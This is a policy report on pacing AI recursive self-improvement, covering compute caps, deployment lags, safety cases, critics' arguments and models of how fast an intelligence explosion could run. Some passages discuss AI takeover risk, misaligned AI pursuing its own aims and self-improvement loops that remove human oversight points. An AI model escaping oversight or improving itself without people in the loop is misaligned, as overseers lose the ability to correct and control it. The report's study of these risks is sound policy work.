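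How well a compute cap would work depends on how much compute good ideas need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much. However, among the improvements that needed significant resources, the requirements doubled every year, so a cap may slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Even an idea that took little compute to develop also needs a training run before it produces a better model. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, which restricts research directly as well as compute.

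*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more favourable to compute caps. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments in a way that rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the paper is better evidence about a slowdown today than about one during takeoff.

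METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% after accounting for Anthropic's strong incentive to give researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. If so, a limit on research compute would affect more of the acceleration than METR's figure suggests, though an incentive to add compute is weaker evidence than a record of how much Anthropic added.

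### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a much weaker measure, because research continues. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. (The project thinks the real figure is slightly higher.)

Researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, so the run starts late but gets more out of each chip. If software efficiency doubles every six months, six weeks of research makes the chips about 17% more productive. A run that would have taken 90 days can reach the same capability in about 77, which recovers nearly two of the six weeks. Meanwhile, the company can keep improving its existing model and use some of the idle chips for experiments.

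The dangerous capabilities may also arrive with a later model, and the company can start training that model on time even if it started this one late. By then, the six missing weeks of training make little difference, because the later training uses better software. The lasting loss is mostly that researchers have a slightly weaker AI assistant for a while. The loss would be larger if they needed the big run itself to learn which of their ideas work at scale.

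Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They can produce a sudden burst of progress when training goes ahead, and other developers may steal or rediscover them in the meantime. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires approval before large training runs. If approval takes six weeks, the next model arrives late, but the research behind it hardly slows. To slow takeoff much, the approver would have to refuse for a long time, or the rule would have to cover the research too.

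### Combining a cap with a deployment lag

A compute cap slows early progress more than a deployment lag does, but slows late progress less. Suppose that, without restrictions, the first stage of takeoff takes ten months and the last takes two. A cap that makes progress three times slower adds 20 months to the first stage and only four to the last. A six-month lag does little in the first stage, when a model from six months ago is nearly as good at research as the newest one. By the last stage, six months covers several rounds of improvement, so having to use the older model slows a company's research much more.

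Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean would combine the cap and the lag if politics allowed, mainly because the cap would slow research immediately and the lag would provide "long-term + structural benefits." The structural benefits presumably include those that the project claimed for its nine-month rule, such as extra time to test a model before it works on its successor. Lifland and Dean slightly prefer caps but call it "very possible" that this will change. They consider the gap small enough that people should push for whichever policy is significantly more feasible.

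That preference is a little surprising, because the AI Futures Project thinks time late in takeoff is worth more. But a cap has the advantage of working even if takeoff is slow.

### Letting development continue only with a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm. If auditors had to accept one before development could continue, the safety case would be an approval requirement with a stated standard.

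In August, the AI Futures Project considered a risk-based system ideal, though it would need more preparation than a cap or a lag. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over the coming period, and the government would set a ceiling on that risk. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Safety cases might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the ceiling would be roughly 1% per company per month. The project admits this is enormous. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

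The main attraction was that assessors could demand more caution as models became more dangerous, which a constant cap can't do. They could also give credit for specific precautions, such as naming someone with the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. The project's concerns were that companies might pressure the assessors and that a system focused on near-term risk would neglect long-term alignment research.

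By November, the project had published an argument against relying on safety cases for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that even if a magic box could identify which deployments would cause direct harm, blocking only those would be a mistake. A company might develop methods for building a dangerous model and have them stolen without ever deploying one. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Slowing down now also gives others better evidence of a company's intentions than promising to stop later.

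Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases would therefore rest on judgements with no principled basis, made under heavy pressure to keep going. As a result, dangerous development might continue with formal approval. Westover also sees a smaller risk that auditors would hold companies back too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

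The magic-box objection is stronger against a rule that examines one deployment at a time than against the August proposal, which would have assessed a company's operations as a whole, though the August post conceded that such assessments could easily miss the effects of theft. The objection about judgement applies to both, and to any approval requirement under which someone must certify a frontier model as safe.

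Westover still wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment for governments to use in deciding how fast AI should progress. In the meantime, Westover would accept cruder rules, such as a six-month lag, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute at 10% of the company's total compute at the end of 2026. That cap would not rise as the company bought more chips. Westover thinks incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are already enough evidence that full-speed development isn't safe, and that governments should slow it down without waiting for better risk assessments.

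## The case that no deliberate brake is needed

Some critics of government efforts to slow AI development expect the feedback loop to stay slow without any rule, because people, messy research and the need for new ideas will hold it back. Others accept that progress could speed up a lot but think a brake would do more harm than good.

### Automating tasks without automating research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI had taken over, and some readers concluded that an intelligence explosion was close. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in a note that they had skipped several steps in the argument. People can delegate a task to AI and still have to help with it. AI can do every task in a project alone while people still run the project. Even full automation of the project may not bring faster progress, and faster progress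 may not lead to further acceleration.

Narayanan's main evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote given in July, comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have now basically reached that point. They ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan's explanation is that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, maintain it, and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI made the coding instant and changed nothing else, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

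Narayanan expects something similar in AI research. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. They still have to do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, "so there will still be a human bottleneck." More output may not mean more progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies.

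The software precedent is a sensible default, but an AI company has fewer outside obstacles than most software firms, because it doesn't have to wait for customers to change how they work.

The keynote also distinguishes weak from strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak form, AI generates many small changes to a model, tests them and keeps the ones that work, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for better settings). The strong form would have to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expects AI to make models faster and more efficient before it makes them more creative, because speed is much easier to check than creativity. But efficiency gains already contribute to recursive self-improvement, so the weak form could matter more than the nickname suggests.

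The argument about creativity has also weakened since July, when Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, now write that AI regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI research to follow, with AIs matching the best human researchers within a couple of years and possibly a couple of months. The inference from mathematics to AI research isn't certain, because mathematics is easier to check than most AI research, but it is harder to dismiss than in the summer.

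Narayanan is not against regulation. In the September note, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for staying in control. People don't have to check every task, as long as the whole process has enough points at which they can oversee it. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those points. Narayanan considers closed loops a "much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power or superintelligence, and welcomes OpenAI's statement on fully autonomous self-improvement: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely."

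This is close to Amodei's view but stricter in one respect. A rule that kept people at the important points in the process would forbid unsupervised chains of models, which a waiting period alone would allow. The rule would also place little extra burden on companies if Narayanan is right that they will need those people anyway. The remaining disagreement with the proponents is mostly about whether to slow the loop while people are still in it.

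### Complexity and friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, makes a more technical case in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He argues that AI progress can take off only if models keep building their successors, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency along the way. Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development, but argues that friction will absorb much of the gain, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

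Some of the friction arises because AI can optimise only narrow targets. Agents are good at lowering a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and Lambert doubts that skill at improving one number will carry over to this.

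Each additional agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Because the agents are copies of similar models, they tend to try similar things. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

Both points rest on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake," the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

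Lambert's last source of friction is office politics. People decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert finds it unlikely that a company would give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish on its own. This slows progress only slightly, but Lambert offers it as reassurance to people who fear losing control. The reassurance lasts only as long as managers believe they choose better than the AI does, and a company that saw a rival profit from letting AI decide would have good reason to do the same. Proponents of a brake could reply that they only want to require the human control over computing power that Lambert expects companies to keep.

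In an earlier Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert argued that AI research depends on messy work with data, which AI would struggle to automate. A reader replied that *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, already allowed for this. It assumed only a fivefold speedup from AI that could do all the coding, and the reader would have guessed threefold. It assumed a 25-fold speedup only later, from AI that could beat people at the whole job, including the messy parts. On this view, complexity determines when AI can take over the research but has less effect on what happens afterwards.

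Measurements don't yet settle the matter. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which counts against Lambert's straight line, although Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

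### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns the intuition that people will remain the slow part into a simple model. A project consists of E decisions. The Greek letter ν (nu) is the share of them that are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person in charge would want. Fixing a routine bug has a ν close to 0, and frontier research has a ν close to 1. The total human effort is

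H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

where v, c and d are the effort per decision that people spend on checking the AI's work, correcting it and dividing the project into pieces. Better AI makes these numbers smaller. But unless they all reach zero, a project twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, more accurate agents that corrected many of their own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36. Effort still grew in proportion to the size of the project. (The simulation illustrates the model and doesn't test it. Liang says openly that the proportionality follows from the assumptions.)

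The argument about extra agents borrows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a program gains from running on many processors. If N agents share the routine work and the novel work has to happen in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / (ν + (1 − ν) / N)

If a tenth of the work is novel, ten agents make the project 5.3 times faster, 100 make it 9.2 times faster and 1,000 make it 9.9 times faster. No number of agents can make it ten times faster. Agents can test many variations of one idea at the same time, but novel work has to happen in sequence because each insight depends on understanding the results of the last one.

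Liang then concedes that the limit applies to adding agents, not to making them think faster. An AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of a person's sequential thinking in less than four days, so the takeoff would be slow only from the AI's point of view. In the example above, that speed would raise the ceiling from tenfold to a thousandfold, although experiments would still take time to run on the chips. Regulators work in calendar time, so the model is much less reassuring for them than it first seems.

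It also gives proponents an argument. If people do a tenth of the work in sequence, the speedup can't exceed tenfold. If they do a hundredth, the limit is 100-fold, and if they do none, they no longer limit it. The last few percent of human work therefore hold the process back the most. Modest gains at companies where people still do a tenth of the work, such as those in Narayanan's software example, are weak evidence about what would happen if people did none of it.

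Liang's assumptions also largely exclude the situation that worries proponents most, a self-improvement loop with no people in it. In the model, people supply the goals and the AI doesn't learn during a project. Liang leaves out AI that pursues its own aims, and considers learning on the job the most likely way for the model to fail.

Liang draws one reassuring conclusion about safety, that a misaligned AI couldn't invent many new capabilities quickly, so people would see warning signs. But the bottleneck does little to slow known cyberattacks or the making of weapons from known biology, because that work is largely routine. Liang expects AI to be "terrifyingly effective at exploiting everything humanity has already discovered" well before it is good at discovery.

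### What a delay could cost

People who think the loop could run fast may still want to let it, and the best reason is medical. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million preventable deaths, as well as lost economic growth and scientific discoveries.

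Amodei replies that pacing doesn't mean halting, and that progress "will still seem fast." Under the proposed waiting period, a hospital or drug company could still use a new model straight away, but patients would wait longer for the benefits of its successors. They would lose more under a pause or a ban on large training runs.

Proponents can also accept the six million figure and still favour a brake. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be nearly 0.4 percentage points to offset the lives lost to the delay. These reductions are small compared with the risks that the AI Futures Project expects, but a delay wouldn't automatically achieve them. Someone who thinks that extinction is extremely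 unlikely, or that companies would waste the extra year, has no reason to accept the delay.

Narayanan's doubts about superintelligence complicate the medical case. Clinical trials are often the hard part of developing a treatment, and they can need thousands of volunteers and take 10 to 15 years. A drug discovered two months later will still usually reach patients two months later. But the length of trials suggests that speeding them up would save more lives than avoiding a 60-day wait, and that Amodei's estimate of five to ten years may be optimistic with or without a brake.

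Delay could also weaken defences. Amodei says AI systems will probably be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If American companies slow down and attackers don't, defenders may have to use older tools. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that attackers may have the advantage in some fields. A model might help someone design a dangerous virus long before anyone can produce a countermeasure, and faster progress would leave even less time to prepare. Anthropic's exemption for security staff avoids part of the problem and, despite its risks, seems sensible for any waiting period.

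### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is meant to control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, used the term for Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The leading companies had made this charge easy for critics to make. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

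Sacks also doubts the alarm itself. In September, he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But people who want regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but still doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

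The charge fits some rules better than others. An audit or a team of resident evaluators may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so such requirements could protect the leaders from newcomers. An approval requirement adds another danger, because officials could choose whose model to hold back and would probably depend on the leading companies for expertise. A fixed waiting period gives companies less to lobby over, falls mainly on those with the most advanced models, and gives their rivals time to catch up. Amodei's version is more open to the charge than a fixed wait alone, because an agency could extend the wait and the proposed law also includes audits and a government power to block models.

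Sacks asks a simpler question, which Bolt (2026) took up in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*: why do companies need the government's permission to slow down? They don't, and Anthropic has slowed itself a little. But a company that stops alone may lose its lead, and Amodei notes that some ways of slowing down together are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. This is a fair answer for the 60-to-90-day wait, but a less convincing excuse for stopping at 14 days.

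*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. (Strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December.) If companies have to pay for the harm their products do, they have a reason to be careful, and nobody has to approve anything in advance. This may well be the better system for ordinary accidents. It works less well for harm too large for any company to pay for, such as the internet-wide botnet that Amodei fears. Product liability also might not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor, because that model isn't on sale.

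A company's self-interest is also a poor guide to whether its proposal is good. The AI Futures Project and MIRI, which don't sell frontier models, want much stronger limits than Amodei does.

### Measures that are useful at any speed

In an IFP report, Fist and colleagues take a more cautious position. They find good evidence that AI companies are automating their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they would start with measures that the government won't regret if the risk turns out to be small.

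Such a measure should target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and it shouldn't slow the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides, or bring other clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. IFP also wants to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. A waiting period imposed by one country would have trouble avoiding the first problem, and an approval requirement the second.

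IFP lists 23 measures that it thinks pass. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the leading companies. Others would protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would be worth doing however fast AI progresses. IFP also wants much more work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used, a field with barely 50 people worldwide by some optimistic estimates. Fist and colleagues warn that without this technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing."

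The list includes preparations for a brake. The testing body would draw up guidelines on how much risk from automated research is too much. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would consider ways to move the company's researchers and chips into safety work or into new uses for existing AI. IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies this yet. Even a paced industry might advance much faster than today's, as long as jumps like the one Anthropic made with Claude Mythos didn't come every day.

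A brake that waits for a threshold is useful only if someone notices the threshold in time, so Westover's comparison with driving towards a cliff applies here. IFP itself says that acceleration could come with little warning and that most of the relevant information stays inside the companies. Yet it would let companies choose whether to publish how much of their research AI does, and would require them to disclose mainly risk management and incidents. Government staff inside the companies might provide the missing information if Congress funded them soon enough.

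Some of the measures could also speed up the loop. IFP wants more electricity and easier data centre construction, partly to extend the American lead and so give the US more time to manage the risks. Without a limit on how companies use the new chips, many of those chips could go into the research that IFP wants time to prepare for.

Proponents of a brake support much of the rest of the list, and several of their proposals depend on it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to start slowing down before the preparations are finished. A short waiting period might count as one of those preparations, since a government could drop it without losing much if the self-improvement loop turned out to be slow.

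## How fast the loop would run without a gate

Proponents and sceptics of a brake first disagree about what happens once AI does the research. Each improvement gives a company a better AI researcher, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if the first effect is stronger, but if the second is stronger, progress jumps when AI takes over and then slows down, so a brake would make less difference. In economists' standard model of these two effects, one number determines which is stronger.

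### The model and the number r

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets the model out in full. Let S be the level of AI software. The speed at which it improves is

speed = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

where a is a constant and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Research effort combines labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, C:

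R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where α (alpha) is the weight on labour. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or cleverer researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. C stays fixed. Putting this into the first formula gives

speed ∝ S^(λα) × S^(1−β) = S^r, with r = 1 + λα − β

Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1, stay the same length if r is 1, and get longer if r is below 1.

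An earlier Forethought paper, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (March 2025), has a simple example. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. That corresponds to an r of about 0.4. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, they last 1.5 months and then a little over one. Here r is about 1.4, and on paper the software becomes infinitely good after eight months. (Real software would hit physical limits first.)

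Forethought also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, λα/β, which this report calls the *returns ratio*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The returns ratio passes 1 exactly when r does, but elsewhere the two can differ widely. With Forethought's middle values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), the returns ratio is well above 1, at 1.2, but r is only 1.05, so each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last.

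### What the estimates rest on

Nobody has to wait for fully automated research to estimate the returns ratio. Human researchers also face ideas that get harder to find, so one can compare how fast their numbers have grown with how fast software has improved. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for six fields, the first five of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Returns ratio, central estimate |
|---|---|
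| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It divides the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out a fizzle. It also measures research effort by counting researchers, which ignores any change in how good they are. It concerns the efficiency of training a model, while the example with the papers depends on the efficiency of running one.

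A more basic problem is that the supply of chips was growing throughout, so some of the improvement in algorithms may have come from the extra experiments those chips made possible. Eth and Davidson first estimated the returns ratio at 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips.

The August paper tries to narrow this range with a chain of adjustments to the figure for image recognition:

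1. Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than running extra copies. Doubling the estimate for this gives 2.8.
2. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains, which brings it to about 4.
3. Compute for experiments would stop growing, which lowers it to about 3.
4. Researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that appear whenever hardware reaches a new scale. That lowers it to 1.7.
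5. Returns will probably have worsened by around 2030, as software gets closer to its limits. That leaves 1.2.

These steps are reasonable, but several are guesses, and the result is close to the dividing line. Without the doubling in the first step, it would be 0.6 and progress would fizzle. That doubling is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

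### Simulated speeds and their odds

Forethought then simulates what happens after a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies labour by 900, but progress speeds up by much less because parallel work overlaps and compute stays fixed. By the formula above, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8 times and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, which multiply to about 15 times. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speedup of 10 times when they were asked directly and 28 times when they were asked about each source of speedup separately. Forethought settles on a cautious median of eight times, with a range from two to 32.

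Forethought also has to guess how far software can improve. It estimates 6 to 16 factors of ten, based partly on how much more efficiently people learn than AI does and partly on how far a learner could surpass people. Forethought acknowledges that the second part is largely guesswork.

Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gives the following odds:

- a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a 40% chance that they happen within four months;
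- a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress happen within one year, and a 10% chance that they happen within four months.

A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall pace, including the gains from extra chips. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

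Forethought says nobody should trust the exact numbers, and some of them follow almost directly from the inputs. The paper gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, which is the share of its chosen range for the returns ratio (0.4 to 3.6) that lies above 1 on a log scale. A range of 0.3 to 2.7 would give 45%.

In the middle case, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump when AI takes over the research. The returns ratio, r, starts at 1.2 and falls steadily as software approaches its limit, reaching 1 about a sixth of the way there. By a rough calculation, acceleration up to that point raises the initial speedup by less than half. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In an example from the March paper, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under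 a year. A gate could therefore be useful even if r is below 1, although it would be slowing a burst of progress rather than a runaway process.

Forethought's model has no gate and assumes that the company never pauses to let people understand developments or check that they are safe. The main version also ignores generation time, though a variant in which training runs take time gives similar odds. Both papers date from 2025, before AI did much of the research at the leading companies.

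### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula for R assumes that extra labour always makes up for some of the missing compute. Sceptics doubt this, because researchers eventually have to run experiments, which need compute. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits the speed of research, no matter how many AI researchers a company has. The formula for R assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

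The elasticity has a large effect on r. With Forethought's middle values, and once AI labour is very plentiful, r is about 1.35 if the elasticity is above 1, 1.05 if it equals 1, and 0.75 if it is below 1. In the last case, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which seems unlikely.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy much more compute per employee. These companies did, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and makes an explosion plausible.

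Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

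The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a test at 1% of the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If that spending is treated as buying compute, which got cheaper, the companies seem to have been replacing people with it. If it is treated as buying large experiments, and their cost rose faster than wages, the companies seem to have been paying more because they couldn't do without them.

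Neither version is convincing. If the first were right, the size of training runs would not have affected the result, but it did. The second rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This practically assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

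Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before that study, replied to a similar argument from Epoch. Epoch had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Estimates from across the economy imply maximum speedups of two to 100 times.

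Davidson, who wrote the reply, thinks a maximum below ten is implausible. An AI lab can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and design better ones, while a washing machine factory has few comparable options. The economic studies also look only at changes in the number of workers, not at what happens when workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

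Davidson also responds to the argument that large experiments are the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

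Davidson's reply still concedes that compute probably imposes a maximum speed, of 30 times today's or more, which would matter mainly in the later stages. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for better software) by 100,000 within a year. That chance is easily high enough to justify thinking about brakes, though it is far from a prediction that this will happen.

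### What 2026 has added

The best evidence from this year is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured the speed of progress at a company whose AI already does much of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over 11 weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks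 than others.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR relied heavily on tasks with clear answers, and performance on messier work may be improving more slowly. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, which would make progress at most 1.4 times as fast.

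METR's result bears more on the initial speedup in Forethought's model than on r. Progress can double in speed because people hand over a larger share of the work to AI, but once AI does all of it, further acceleration depends on r. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and software accounts for half of normal progress, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. Forethought's lowest value for the speedup from *full* automation was two, so the bottom of its range now looks too low. Tadepalli's figure would imply a software speedup of at most 1.8, which would give no reason to change the range.

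Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is closer to evidence about r, because strong diminishing returns would mean a high β. But one year is a short time to notice them, and compute was also growing.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, doubling output makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

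In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

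These rates are rising quickly, but they measure the supply of AI labour, whereas r depends on what that labour achieves. Even if agents took over 46% of a researcher's work and needed no supervision, the researcher could be at most 1.9 times as fast. Failed attempts and checking the agents' work would reduce the gain. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

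#### Forecasts and opinions

METR's assessment has changed forecasts a great deal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, both members of the project, raised that figure to about 75% in July. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speedup due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of the project's forecasters now think that a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that fully automates AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

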